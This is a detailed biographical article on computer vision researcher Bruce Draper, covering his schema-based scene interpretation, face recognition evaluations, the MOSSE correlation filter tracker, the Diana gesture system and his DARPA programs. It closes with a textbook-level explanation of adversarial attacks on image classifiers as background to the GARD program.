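# Bruce Draper: computer vision researcher, Colorado State University professor and DARPA program manager

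## Education and early work on teaching computers to see, 1984–1996

Bruce Draper is an American computer scientist who works on computer vision, the study of how to program computers to extract information from images and video. He chairs the computer science department at Colorado State University, which he joined in 1996 and left for four years to manage research programs at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA funds research for the US Department of Defense but does none in house. Its program managers serve limited terms and pay universities and companies, which DARPA calls performers, to do the work.

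In his vita, Draper gives these dates:

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1984 | BS in computer science, Yale University |
| 1987 | MS in computer science, University of Massachusetts Amherst |
| 1993 | PhD in computer and information science, University of Massachusetts Amherst |
| 1993–1996 | Senior postdoctoral research scientist, University of Massachusetts Amherst |
| 1996–2001 | Assistant professor, Colorado State University |
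| 2001–2010 | Associate professor, Colorado State (2006: visiting scholar in psychology, Harvard University) |
| 2010–2019 | Professor, Colorado State |
| 2019–2023 | Program manager, Information Innovation Office, DARPA |
| 2023– | Chair of computer science, Colorado State |

Much of his research combines computer vision with machine learning, in which a program improves from examples or feedback, so people do not have to write every rule by hand. In supervised learning, the examples are labeled with the right answers. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions without being given the right answers, and rewards for good outcomes gradually shape its choices. A neural network is one kind of learning program, made of simple units joined by numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are right. Neural networks dominate computer vision today, but in the 1980s the vision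 group at Amherst wrote down, object by object, what its members knew about finding things in pictures.

A digital image is a grid of numbers. Standard routines can group neighboring pixels of similar color into regions and join sharp changes in brightness into lines. On an ordinary outdoor photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, they could return more than 4,000 lines and 300 regions. The difficulty was that few of these matched a whole object. A road breaks into pieces where it runs into shadow, and a line may be the edge of a wall, the edge of a shadow or a bit of bark.

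### The schema system

Allen Hanson and Edward Riseman, who led the Amherst group, had published a design for VISIONS, a system for interpreting scenes, in 1978. Its upper layer, the schema system, turned regions and lines into named objects. Draper, Collins, John Brolio, Hanson and Riseman described this layer in full in *The Schema System* (1989).

A schema is a program for finding one kind of object, such as a road or a telephone pole. Its designer first lists the evidence that could count for or against the object's presence. The designer then writes one or more strategies, short control programs that fix which image routines to run and in what order. Last, the designer writes a function that converts the collected evidence into a confidence level on a five-step scale from "no evidence" to "strong belief".

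The schema for road shoulders is among the simplest. Shoulders in New England are dirt or gravel with no distinct shape, so the designer relied on color, texture and position. A general-purpose classifier compares a region's color with stored values for road shoulders and gives it a score from −10 to 10. Scores above 1 count in favor, scores below −1 count against, and scores in between are neutral. If the color is wrong, the strategy skips the texture test to save time. A region gets the highest confidence level if it has the right color and texture and lies beside a region confidently identified as road.

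That last condition requires schemas to exchange results. Interpretation starts from a "seed" schema, such as the one for a road scene, which launches schemas for the objects that the scene should contain. Each launched copy runs as a separate process and keeps its rough work in a private data store called the local blackboard. When it has a hypothesis worth sharing, it posts it to a global blackboard, which any other schema can read. Each post follows a fixed format that gives the object's class, the patch of image it covers, links to its parts, and the confidence level. If a road-shoulder schema needs a road and none has been posted yet, it can leave a test on the blackboard and suspend itself. The system restarts it when a matching road appears.

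The exchange let the road and line schemas cover more of the picture than either could have alone. Color and texture identify the road surface well in sunlight but poorly in shade. The painted line is too thin to have a measurable texture, but its long parallel edges often continue into the shadow. The road schema posts a partial road, the line schema finds nearby edges and follows them into the distance, and the road schema then extends its region along the line.

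Conflicts between schemas were harder to resolve. When two schemas claimed the same patch, the system used special rules if the designers had foreseen the confusion, as with tree trunks and telephone poles. Otherwise it chose the claim with the higher confidence. It broke ties using color and texture, which the team called "a weak and inherently errorful method".

The 1989 paper presents results on four road scenes from around Amherst and three house scenes. The system labeled most of the objects it had schemas for and left blank those it had no schemas for, including a barn that fills much of one picture. In the same picture, it missed the left-hand road line. It had formed the correct hypothesis but could not gather enough support, because the designers' road model treated every painted line as optional. The results are labeled pictures with no accuracy score, and seven scenes are very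 few. An earlier conference paper by Draper, Brolio and colleagues, *Image Interpretation by Distributed Cooperative Processes* (1988), reported experiments on nine images from two kinds of scene. Each interpretation in the 1989 work took one to two hours, not counting the initial extraction of regions and lines, and the parallel processes that the design depended on were only simulated, on a single machine.

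Building the schemas by hand was a bigger problem than the system's slow running speed. Each of the two collections of schemas covered 15 objects, and the team thought that serious research on large collections would need 50 to 100. For every object, someone had to guess which features and routines would work, try them, and adjust the thresholds until the results looked right. Four years later, in *Learning Object Recognition Strategies*, Draper (1993) conceded that this labor had confined the system to toy domains. A vehicle that steers by landmarks might need hundreds of schemas. Nobody could say how often a hand-built schema would fail, and a change of surroundings could mean starting over.

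### The thesis: learning which routine to run next

Draper's doctoral thesis automated most of the human designer's work, while other groups facing the same bottleneck built better tools for the designer. His Schema Learning System (SLS) used the library of vision routines that researchers had accumulated over decades and learned from training images how to combine them. A teacher marked the right answer in each image, such as the center of a tree, and set a tolerance, such as three pixels.

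SLS treats recognition as a series of choices about a hypothesis, which may be a region, a line, a curve or a position in space. The state, which Draper calls a knowledge state, is what the program has measured about the hypothesis so far. The actions are the routines in the library. Some measure a feature, such as a region's compactness, and so move the hypothesis to a new knowledge state. Others turn the hypothesis into a more abstract one, for example by fitting a curve to a region's outline. Every action takes computing time. Rather than maximizing a reward, the system looks for a strategy that succeeds on every training image, if the library allows it, and then tries to reduce the computing time that strategy needs.

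Draper's first test was on a tree beside a footpath on the Amherst campus, using 21 photographs from a hundred-foot stretch of the path. The steps in the library were to split the image into regions, keep those with the color and texture of foliage, merge neighbors, smooth the outline, and fit a parabola whose axis marks the middle of the tree. The center of the region itself would have been misleading whenever something hid part of the tree. Merging had three settings, and smoothing had three and could also be skipped, so there were twelve possible routes from image to parabola.

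In training, SLS runs every route on every image and traces each correct parabola back through the steps that produced it. It uses these histories to find the combinations of steps and tests that would have yielded at least one correct parabola in every training image. It then keeps the combination that generates the fewest hypotheses in total, on the reasoning that most computing time is spent on false ones.

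What remains is the order of the tests. Before fitting a parabola, for example, the strategy may require that a region be compact, near grass and near sky. Failing any one test is enough for rejection, so the order affects the cost. Draper's rule for the expected cost of settling a hypothesis in state *n* is

EDC(*n*) = min over *v* of [ C(*v*) + Σ P(*f* | *n*, *v*) · EDC(*n* ∪ *f*) ]

Here *v* is a routine that the program could run next, C(*v*) is its cost, *f* ranges over the results it might return, and P is the probability of each result, estimated from the training images. The expected cost is zero once the program has accepted or rejected the hypothesis, so SLS can work backward from those end points. In Draper's example, test A costs 1.0, test B costs 1.2, and a hypothesis has a one in three chance of passing whichever test comes first. Starting with A costs 1.0 + 0.33 × 1.2, or 1.4,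 on average, while starting with B costs 1.2 + 0.33 × 1.0, or 1.53, so SLS runs A first. It makes all such choices during training, so it does little more than look them up in a table when a new image arrives.

Draper trained the system on 20 of the photographs, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until each had been the test image. SLS produced a parabola within three pixels of the tree's center in 18 of the 21 trials. A separate classifier, which picked the candidate most like the training examples, chose a correct one in 17, or 81%. SLS failed to produce a good candidate for the three photographs on which only one of the smoothing settings worked. When one of these was the test image, none of the 20 training photographs required that setting, so SLS had left it out.

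The next test seemed harder, but SLS did slightly better on it. SLS had to recover the distance and orientation of the Marcus Engineering Building from the same photographs, using a wire-frame model copied from blueprints. Draper counts 18 successes in 21, or 86%, but two of those 18 poses had orientation errors of 6.95 and 6.21 degrees, which exceeded his five-degree tolerance. Excluding them leaves 16 successes. In the last test, the camera could be anywhere in a 200-by-300-foot courtyard, facing some part of a large L-shaped research building. With nine training images per trial, SLS got the pose right in 4 of 10 trials.

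Draper also wanted each strategy to come with a forecast of its own performance, which no hand-built schema had. The forecasts of running time were accurate on average, with 453 seconds predicted for the tree and 457 measured, although single runs took from 211 to 824 seconds. For reliability, he adapted a result by the theorist Leslie Valiant to derive a rule of thumb that doubling the training set halves the worst-case chance of failure. He thought the courtyard test supported this rule, since it had about half as many training images. It was weaker support than he suggested, because by his own count failures rose roughly fourfold, from 3 in 21 on the first building to 6 in 10 on the second, and the second task was plainly more difficult.

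All these samples were small, and Draper called the tests demonstrations rather than definitive experiments. Exploring a single image could take two hours on his machine, which ruled out training sets of more than about twenty images. People still had to supply the routines, their candidate settings and the three-dimensional models by hand. SLS also learned each object separately, so it lost the cooperation between schemas that had been the most attractive feature of the earlier system.

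### Riseman, Hanson and Barto

Riseman chaired the thesis committee and Hanson sat on it. Draper calls them teachers, employers and mentors as well as advisors in his acknowledgments, and the thesis developed directly from their laboratory's software. Andrew Barto's role is less clear. Draper describes the thesis on his research page as work on reinforcement learning, done under Riseman and Hanson with advice from Barto, their Amherst colleague and one of the founders of that field.

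The 1993 text does not fit the label well. In it, Draper describes learning "under supervision", from images with the answers marked, and his acknowledgments thank many people but not Barto. They credit Paul Utgoff, another committee member, with introducing him to Valiant's work, and James Smith with clarifying his use of decision trees. Still, the later description has some basis. States, actions, and a value computed backward from the end of a sequence are common in reinforcement learning, and the cost rule above has the same form as the equations used there. But SLS does not learn by trial and error, because it tries everything once, in advance, and then calculates.

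### Unmanned ground vehicles, 1993–1996

Draper had chosen his test objects as landmarks for a robot. His thesis describes a hypothetical vehicle that starts from a known spot and estimates its position by dead reckoning, adding up its own movements. Errors accumulate, so the vehicle periodically looks for a landmark on its map and corrects its estimate. A tree gives only a bearing, and the vehicle needs two bearings to fix its position, but a single building is enough if the program can recover its pose.

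After his doctorate, Draper stayed at Amherst for three years to work on DARPA's unmanned ground vehicle program. The program was expected to ease the shortage of training data that had limited his thesis by giving the group a Mobile Perception Laboratory that could collect many images quickly. Draper hoped the laboratory's position estimates would supply the correct answers for training, so that no one would have to mark them by hand. Programmers on the project were also rewriting the slowest vision routines from Lisp into C, a faster language.

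The group's papers from 1994 deal largely with making the parts work together. Draper's list, *Publications*, includes one he wrote with Claude Fennema, Benny Rochwerger, Riseman and Hanson on integration for navigation aboard the Mobile Perception Laboratory, and another on integrating visual procedures for mobile perception. Rochwerger led two more with the same colleagues, one on an architecture for reactive behavior, in which a vehicle responds to sensor data as it moves, and the other on executing such behavior during autonomous navigation.

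*Knowledge-Directed Vision* (Draper, Hanson and Riseman, 1996), a review of the problems of control, learning and integration, lists Draper's affiliation as Colorado State on its title page. Ross Beveridge, who had been in the Amherst laboratory with Draper and contributed the shape-matching routine to his thesis, became his co-director at Colorado State's computer vision laboratory.

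## Research with Ross Beveridge at Colorado State University, 1996–2019

Draper and Beveridge ran the Computer Vision Lab together until 2019. According to Draper's *Research Background*, the lab began with outdoor color images and machine learning for vision, a rare combination at the time, and later expanded into other subjects. In his vita, Draper counts more than 150 peer-reviewed publications with a total of 14,478 citations. His h-index is 51, meaning that 51 of them have at least 51 citations each. These figures, like the other citation counts below, come from Google Scholar on August 23, 2025. One paper, on tracking objects in video, accounts for almost a third of the citations.

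Draper was general chair of the 1999 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), one of the field's main meetings. With Wim Böhm and Walid Najjar, the lab turned image-processing programs into circuits on field-programmable gate arrays, chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture. The lab also worked on computational models of human vision, and Draper spent his 2006 sabbatical at Harvard with the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn. In the summer of 2012, the lab joined Trevor Darrell of Berkeley and Christopher Geyer of the robot maker iRobot to recognize actions in video for DARPA's Mind's Eye project.

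### Testing face recognition

A face photograph of 60 by 50 pixels is a list of 3,000 numbers. A program can shorten the list with principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the average face from every training image and finds the direction, in the space of possible images, along which the faces differ most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. If the columns of a matrix X are the training faces with the average removed, these directions are the eigenvectors of XXᵀ. Each direction is also an image, called an eigenface. The program represents a photograph as a short list of numbers that record how much of each eigenface it contains. To identify someone, it computes this list for the new photograph and returns the stored face whose list is nearest.

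PCA makes the numbers describing each photograph uncorrelated, which rules out only straight-line relationships between them. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for parts that are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. "Local" ICA makes the component images independent, and each tends to cover a small patch of the face. "Global" ICA instead makes the numbers independent, and the component images spread over the whole face, as eigenfaces do.

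Published comparisons of PCA and ICA contradicted each other. Marian Stewart Bartlett had reported that ICA was better, while Kyungim Baek, working with Draper and Beveridge, had found the opposite. Draper, Baek, Bartlett and colleagues (2003) tried to explain the disagreement in *Recognizing faces with PCA and ICA*.

The team took its photographs from FERET, a standard collection, and trained each method on 500 of them, keeping 200 components. The program then matched new photographs against a gallery of 1,196 stored faces. In 1,195 of the new photographs the person had a different expression, and in 194 the lighting was different. Another 722 were taken up to 1,031 days after the stored picture, 234 of them at least 18 months later.

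The team also varied how the program measured the distance between two lists. City-block distance adds up the differences, and Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance. Cosine distance depends on the angle between the lists, and Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after rescaling every component to the same spread.

A second task was to recognize facial actions, such as movement of a particular muscle group around the brow. It used image sequences of 20 people, cropped to the upper half of the face, with each person's neutral expression subtracted. The table's identity scores for ICA use cosine distance.

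| Method | Identity, all photographs | Identity, changed lighting | Facial actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global ICA | 64.3% | 51.0% | 75.9% |
| PCA, city-block | 57.3% | 20.6% | 79.0% |
| PCA, Mahalanobis | 56.2% | 39.7% | 58.5% |
| Local ICA | 50.6% | 5.7% | 88.1% |
| PCA, Euclidean | 49.2% | 4.6% | 85.0% |

Global ICA performed best on every set of identity photographs, and local ICA performed best on facial actions. The team had expected local features to do well on facial actions because an expression moves localized groups of muscles. (Global ICA is listed as best for facial actions in the abstract, but local ICA is listed as best in both the results and the conclusion.) Most of the earlier disagreement can be explained by the different comparisons made. Baek had compared city-block PCA with local ICA, while Bartlett had compared global ICA with Euclidean PCA, and the 2003 figures are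 consistent with both sets of results.

A seven-point lead could still be due to chance in which photographs the team used. McNemar's test uses only the faces on which one method succeeds and the other fails, and checks whether they split more unevenly than expected by chance. Global ICA's lead over city-block PCA was significant at the 97% level. The team also retrained both forms of ICA and city-block PCA on ten random sets of 500 photographs, and the three methods ranked in the same order every time.

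The lead was therefore probably real, but independence may not have caused it. Vicente, Hoyer and Hyvärinen (2006) argued that "whitened" PCA, in which every component has the same spread, may in some cases give the same results as ICA. The 2003 results fit that argument. Once the data are whitened, global ICA ideally only rotates them, which leaves distances and angles unchanged. PCA with Mahalanobis distance, which has the whitening built in, scored 56.2%, close to the 55.3% for global ICA with Euclidean distance. Global ICA reached 64.3% only with cosine distance, and the team reported no test of whitened PCA with that distance, so the choice of distance may explain much of the gain.

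The lab also released software so that others could run comparisons of this kind. Beveridge traces the project to DARPA sponsorship in 2000 (*Research page for Ross Beveridge*). *The CSU face identification evaluation system* (Beveridge, Bolme and colleagues, 2005) describes a package with standard image preparation, four recognition algorithms, analysis tools and scripts for standard experiments. Without shared preparation, one system might beat another only because its images were better cropped or corrected for lighting. Beveridge, Draper and the statistician Geof Givens had also published a resampling test, which repeatedly draws new samples of the photographs to measure how often one algorithm still beats another.

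With Jonathon Phillips of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the lab studied what makes some faces harder to recognize than others. As Beveridge explains, the group used generalized linear models to separate the effects of factors such as a person's age and the focus of the image. A common model of this type is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where *p* is the probability of a correct match, each *x* is a factor, and each *b* is that factor's effect with the others held fixed. Without such a model, a tester could credit age with an effect that really came from blurred pictures. From 2007 to 2009 the group applied this approach to three algorithms from the Face Recognition Vendor Test of 2006. One of the resulting papers, on predicting performance from image quality, won a best paper award in 2008, according to Colorado State University's *Face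 Recognition Vendor Test 2006 Studies*.

### The correlation filter tracker

*Visual Object Tracking using Adaptive Correlation Filters* (2010) grew out of work with a student, David Bolme, who wrote it with Beveridge, Draper and Yui Man Lui. It addressed the problem of finding an object in all the later frames of a video, given its position in the first. The paper has 4,555 citations, five times as many as any other on Draper's publication list.

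A correlation filter is a template that a tracking program compares with every position in a search window. The program takes the position with the strongest response as its estimate of where the object has moved. A template cut from the first frame also responds to the background, so the team computed one designed to produce a single sharp peak. They called it MOSSE, for minimum output sum of squared error.

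The calculation uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. In that form, comparing the template with every position takes only one multiplication per frequency. The filter is

H* = Σ(G ⊙ F*) / Σ(F ⊙ F*)

F is the Fourier transform of a training image, and H is the transform of the filter. G is the transform of the desired response, a small bell-shaped peak over the object's center. The star marks the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of a number's imaginary part. Multiplication (⊙) and division both work frequency by frequency, and the sums run over the training images. The formula gives the filter that minimizes Σ|F ⊙ H* − G|², the total squared difference between the actual and desired responses.

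For example, at a single frequency, two training images might have F = 2 and F = 1, with a desired response of G = 1 for both. The stars have no effect here because the numbers are real. Then H* = (1×2 + 1×1) / (2×2 + 1×1) = 3/5, and the filter's responses are 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 and 1 × 3/5 = 0.6. No single value of H* gives 1 for both images, but 3/5 gives the smallest total squared error, 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

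Bolme, Draper and Beveridge had published an earlier filter in 2009 that computed an exact answer for each image and averaged the answers. In this example it would average 1/2 and 1 to get 0.75, with a squared error of about 0.31. The average is much worse when an image has little energy at some frequency. If the second F were 0.01, its exact answer would be 100 and the average would be about 50, while the MOSSE formula would still give about 0.5. The earlier method needed many training images to smooth out these extreme values. MOSSE can start from one frame, which the program turns into eight training images by slightly distorting the window around the object.

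The object's appearance changes as it turns or moves into shade, so the program keeps the top and bottom of the fraction as running averages, A and B:

Aᵢ = η Gᵢ ⊙ Fᵢ* + (1 − η) Aᵢ₋₁

Bᵢ = η Fᵢ ⊙ Fᵢ* + (1 − η) Bᵢ₋₁

The filter for frame *i* is Aᵢ/Bᵢ. The team set the learning rate η to 0.125, so each new frame gets an eighth of the total weight, and an older frame's weight halves about every five frames.

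Because the tracker constantly updates its filter, if a tree hides the object, the filter may learn the tree's appearance instead. The program therefore measures how far the peak stands above the rest of the response. It takes the peak's height, subtracts the mean of all values outside an 11-by-11-pixel square around the peak, and divides by their standard deviation. This ratio was normally between 20 and 60, and a drop to about 7 indicated that something had hidden the object or that the tracker had lost it. The tracker can then stop updating and resume if the object reappears.

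The tracker ran at a median of 669 updates per second on one processor of a MacBook Pro after the team rewrote the slow parts in C. Cameras of the time produced 25 to 30 frames per second. The published speeds of two rival trackers were 25 and 7.5 frames per second, though on different computers.

The evidence on accuracy was more limited. The team tested the filters on seven videos and judged the tracking by eye. The filters followed the target perfectly in four videos, but in another they drifted from the center of a face to an eye when the head turned. To compare MOSSE with other trackers, the team relied on videos that those trackers' developers had posted, and concluded that MOSSE did as well or better. Unlike some of the slower trackers, MOSSE did not estimate the object's size or orientation.

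Draper writes that the work "revolutionized" object tracking, and later papers give the claim some support. Bertinetto (2016), in *Staple Complementary Learners*, credits Bolme's team with first applying correlation filters to adaptive tracking, using grayscale images, and describes how others extended them to several channels of image features. *High-Speed Tracking with Kernelized Correlation Filters* (2014) kept the fast Fourier calculation and added a kernel, a mathematical device for drawing curved boundaries between object and background with little extra computation. The resulting tracker ran at hundreds of frames per second and beat the leading trackers on 50 videos. *Learning Background-Aware Correlation Filters for Visual Tracking* (2017) still reported better accuracy than trackers based on deep neural networks, which have many layers. Deep networks have since largely replaced these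 filters at the top of tracking benchmarks. The first to do so were Siamese networks, which learn from large video collections to match a stored view of the target with each new frame. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, followed.

### Gesture recognition and Diana

From 2015 to 2019 the lab focused on nonverbal communication, with funding from Communicating with Computers (CwC), a DARPA program on interaction through speech, gesture and other channels. Draper later managed the program. The lab's main product was Diana, an animated on-screen figure that builds structures from virtual blocks under a person's direction.

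Three universities built the system. Draper credits James Pustejovsky's laboratory at Brandeis with Diana and the reasoning software, and Jaime Ruiz's laboratory at the University of Florida with collecting the gestures. Colorado State wrote the program that recognized them in real time. The gestures came from studies in which untrained people worked together on a task, so users did not have to learn gestures invented by engineers.

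*Diana's World* (Krishnaswamy, Narayana and colleagues, 2020) describes sessions in which the user faces a screen with a microphone and a Kinect, a camera that records depth as well as color. Neural networks classify up to 34 gestures from hand position, arm motion and body pose, while other software transcribes and parses speech. The modules exchange results through a blackboard, as the schemas did in Draper's 1980s work.

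To have Diana put the red block on the green one, the user can say so in a full sentence, or point to the red block and say "on the green block". The user can also name the red block, make a claw with one hand to mean "grab it", and point to the green block. Diana holds an incomplete instruction until another word or gesture completes it. If the user points at a spot with several blocks, Diana suggests one and asks whether it is right. The user can also interrupt a wrong move by saying "wait" and naming another block, and Diana then keeps the action but changes its destination. The first version could not be interrupted this way because it was limited to taking turns, according to the project's website, Embodied HCI.

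Draper demonstrated Diana to DARPA's director, Steven Walker, on May 31, 2018, as reported in Colorado State University's *Director of U.S. military research visits infectious disease, energy, computer vision labs* (2018). In a recorded session on June 11, a user built a staircase with the program, which was also meant to teach the user how to work with it. At first it often asked for confirmation and showed alternatives, such as a thumbs-up in place of a spoken "yes". Draper says the blocks moved faster as the program recorded more of what the user knew, though a small purple block gave trouble at the end. *Diana's World*, a short demonstration paper, gives no figures for how often sessions succeed or how long they take.

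There is stronger evidence for the gesture recognition. Hands carry most of the information in a gesture but fill little of the picture, so Narayana, Beveridge and Draper (2018), in *Gesture Recognition*, built a network with separate channels for the whole frame, the left hand and the right hand. Each region has four channels, for color, depth, and the motion in each, and a network with few connections combines the results from all twelve. Accuracy rose from a previous best of 67.71% to 82.07% on ChaLearn IsoGD, a public benchmark, and from 83.8% to 91.28% on a benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA. In both cases the method removed more than 40% of the remaining errors. These benchmarks test the recognition of separate gestures, which is only part of what Diana has to do in conversation.

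### Comparing Inception and ResNet

By the late 2010s, many computer vision researchers were competing to design better convolutional neural networks, which pass small learned filters over an image in many successive layers. In *Inception and ResNet features are (almost) equivalent*, Draper, Beveridge and McNeely-White (2020) asked how much the designs really differed. Inception runs filters of several sizes side by side, while ResNet adds shortcuts that carry information past some of its layers. Both were trained on the same photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection.

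Just before its final decision, such a network reduces an image to a list of features, and a simple classifier then turns the list into scores for 1,000 kinds of object. Let *f*_A and *f*_B be the feature lists from two networks, and C_B the classifier of network B. The test looks for one fixed matrix M such that

M *f*_A(*x*) ≈ *f*_B(*x*)

for every image *x*. An extra entry in the list allows M to add a constant as well, which makes the mapping affine. The program then feeds M *f*_A(*x*) to C_B and counts the correct answers. M can only stretch, rotate and mix the features, so it cannot make up for a network that failed to extract the information.

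Draper and his co-authors found that such a mapping worked well in both directions, though not equally. Inception extracted the information that ResNet did, sometimes more robustly, while ResNet extracted most but not all of what Inception did. *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces* (McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the lab without Draper, reports scores for the same two networks. Inception's features scored 80.4% with its own classifier and 79.6% with ResNet's. ResNet's features scored 78.7% with its own classifier and 76.4% with Inception's, so Inception's features did better than ResNet's even with ResNet's classifier. Across ten networks, the median relative loss from switching classifiers was 1.9% and the worst was 11.6%.

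High accuracy after mapping does not by itself prove that the features are alike. McNeely-White and colleagues showed that when B has more features than there are object classes, and its classifier has full rank, someone who knows both classifiers can always choose M so that C_B M = C_A. The combined system then gives exactly A's answers, even if B's features are random. To avoid this, the team fitted M only to the two sets of features, without using the classifiers or the image labels. As a check, they mapped trained networks onto one with random weights, and accuracy fell below 0.1%, about chance level.

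Because the two networks were similar, Draper and his co-authors suggested that the choice of training images may matter more than the choice of design. Their experiment could not settle this, because both networks had learned from the same images. The follow-up included four face recognition networks, some of which had learned from different collections of people, and mapping between them reduced accuracy by at most 1%. The shared task may therefore matter more than the particular images. The face result also has privacy implications. McNeely-White and colleagues report that researchers used such a mapping to identify a person whose name was withheld in one database, matching the face to a named entry in another.

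## Running AI programs at DARPA, 2019–2023

Draper joined DARPA's Information Innovation Office in 2019 and managed five research programs there over about four years. One of them, Communicating with Computers, had funded his laboratory's work on Diana. DARPA awarded him its Meritorious Service Medal in 2023.

### What a program manager does

Kathleen Fisher, who managed programs in the same office from 2011 to 2014, describes the job in *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021). A new manager usually arrives with an idea and tests it against a list of questions by George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the mid-1970s. The manager has to explain without jargon what the program would do, how people do it today, what is new, and who would care. The list also covers risks, cost, time, and the tests that would show success halfway through and at the end. The manager then gets thirty minutes to pitch the idea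 to the agency's leaders and thirty more to answer questions.

If they approve, the manager publishes a call for proposals and chooses performers with help from a panel of government experts. The manager then visits the teams, drops approaches that no longer look promising, and looks for results that are ready to use outside the laboratory. Fisher's program used mathematical proofs to build software that is hard to hack. In 2017, three years after Fisher left, professional hackers tried to disrupt the flight of a Boeing helicopter and failed, even though they already had access to part of its mission computer.

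Accounts of the time limit vary. Draper puts it at five years and thinks it keeps the agency fresh, while Fisher gives a maximum of six. Managers typically serve less than five years according to DARPA's *Program Managers*, and the current job description, DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, offers two years with a possible extension to four. A program can easily outlast its manager, and Draper lists three of his five as inherited:

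| Program | Created or inherited | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance (PTG) | Created | Combine augmented reality and AI to guide people through physical tasks |
| Geometries of Learning (GoL) | Created | Use geometry to predict how deep neural networks behave in new conditions |
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) | Inherited | Develop and distribute defenses against adversarial attacks |
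| Learning with Less Labeling (LwLL) | Inherited | Train neural networks with fewer labeled examples |
| Communicating with Computers (CwC) | Inherited | Improve how people and machines work together through speech, gesture and other channels |

### Conversation and labeled data

Paul Cohen and Dave Gunning managed CwC before Draper. The teams it funded built software that helped people write stories, compose music, stack blocks or explore the biology of cancer. Such tasks are hard to grade because they have no single right answer. *Hallmarks of Human-Machine Collaboration* (Kozierok, Aberdeen and colleagues, 2021) describes the method that MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, used to evaluate the program.

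They defined eight properties of a good partner and broke each into observable signs, such as whether the machine takes the initiative when appropriate. Evaluators used a system's logs to count how often it met or missed each sign, and they surveyed users. Diana provided a good example by interpreting a pointing gesture from the user's point of view, and a bad one by producing a distracting picture of something physically impossible. The 2021 report explains the method but gives no scores.

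LwLL began under another manager, Wade Shen. DARPA (2018) announced that the program aimed to cut the labeled data needed to build a model by a factor of a million, for example from a million images to one. Even a change of microphone or room acoustics can force a team to label new training examples, so the program also aimed to cut the number needed to adapt an existing model from millions to hundreds. Draper was in charge by November 2019, when the University of British Columbia announced that it had won a $1.3 million share of the work (UBC, 2019).

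### Guiding people through physical tasks

Draper created the Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance (PTG) program to help service members do jobs beyond their present training, which he calls upskilling. DARPA's solicitation for the program offered about $40 million.

The user wears a camera, a microphone and an augmented reality headset, which draws graphics over their view. As DARPA's *PTG* explains, the assistant first learns the task from checklists, illustrated manuals and training videos. It then compares what the camera and microphone pick up with the steps it has learned, and gives the next step or points out a mistake through speech or graphics. New York University's team also built software to shorten instructions for the headset and to study the user's mental workload, according to NYU VIDA Lab's *PTG*.

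MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which evaluated the prototypes independently, first had the teams prepare for three cooking tasks, making pinwheel sandwiches, pour-over coffee and a microwaved mug cake. Its evaluators spent four weeks making deliberate mistakes and testing the systems in poor light. No system was best overall, and at least one system missed each error. The next round moved to military tasks, including applying a tourniquet and going through preflight checks in a Black Hawk helicopter.

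There are some figures from the University of Michigan, which had one of the PTG teams. Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, had 12 students make tea, pinwheels and a dessert quesadilla and apply a tourniquet. Each student did every task unaided, with paper instructions and with an AI assistant, in varying order. These are the results for first attempts:

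| Guidance | Success rate | Step error rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 38.8% | 106 seconds |
| Paper instructions | 28.6% | 18.4% | 144 seconds |
| AI assistant | 70.0% | 16.4% | 187 seconds |

The unaided students got only the task's name and a brief goal, so paper instructions are the fairer comparison. Students using the assistant did much better on whole tasks than those using paper, but barely better on individual steps. With 12 people and four tasks, there were at most 48 first attempts across the three methods, so chance could account for part of the gap. Students who had started with the assistant later succeeded unaided 66.7% of the time, against 50% for those who had started with paper, which is weak evidence that the assistant also taught them the task. Students rated the relevance of the assistant's answers at only 2.67 out of 5.

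### How adversarial attacks work

GARD dealt with adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes to an AI system's inputs or training data that make it behave wrongly. In an interview with Federal News Network, Draper compared them to "camouflage for machines" and described three kinds.

An attacker who can reach the data stream can alter the input directly, often too slightly for a person to notice. The standard example is the fast gradient sign method:

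x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and J measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the error. The method changes every pixel's brightness by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the error.

Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. Suppose a program scores a 3,000-pixel image by multiplying each pixel by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adding the results. Random changes of 0.01 to every pixel mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.05. If every change has the same sign as its pixel's weight, the score moves by 3,000 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 3. In *Leveraging linear mapping for model-agnostic adversarial defense*, Jamil, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this method to reduce a network's accuracy in classifying small photographs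 from 85% to 39%.

In a physical attack, the attacker changes the scene rather than the data. In one widely cited case, a program read a stop sign with a few visual alterations as a 45 mph speed limit sign. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished system fails.

Draper pointed out that attackers can reach an AI system through its camera or microphone, without the network connection that ordinary hackers usually need. He thought the problem affected most forms of AI, including systems that analyze financial records.

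### GARD's aims and tools

DARPA announced GARD in February 2019 in *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence*, in which program manager Hava Siegelmann explained its purpose. In *How to secure AI systems*, a 2023 Open Source Initiative podcast, Draper said that another manager, whom he did not name, had started the project but had to leave DARPA unexpectedly. Draper took over shortly before the research began. He already knew the subject because many of the early attacks had come from computer vision.

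The program aimed to build defenses that work against broad classes of attack, since existing ones tended to stop only the attacks their designers had in mind. It also sought a theory that would cover attacks nobody had thought of yet, and tools for measuring how vulnerable a system is. Draper gave the number of performers as 13 in one interview and about 15 in a later one. Universities did most of the work on new algorithms, and companies did most of the work on testing.

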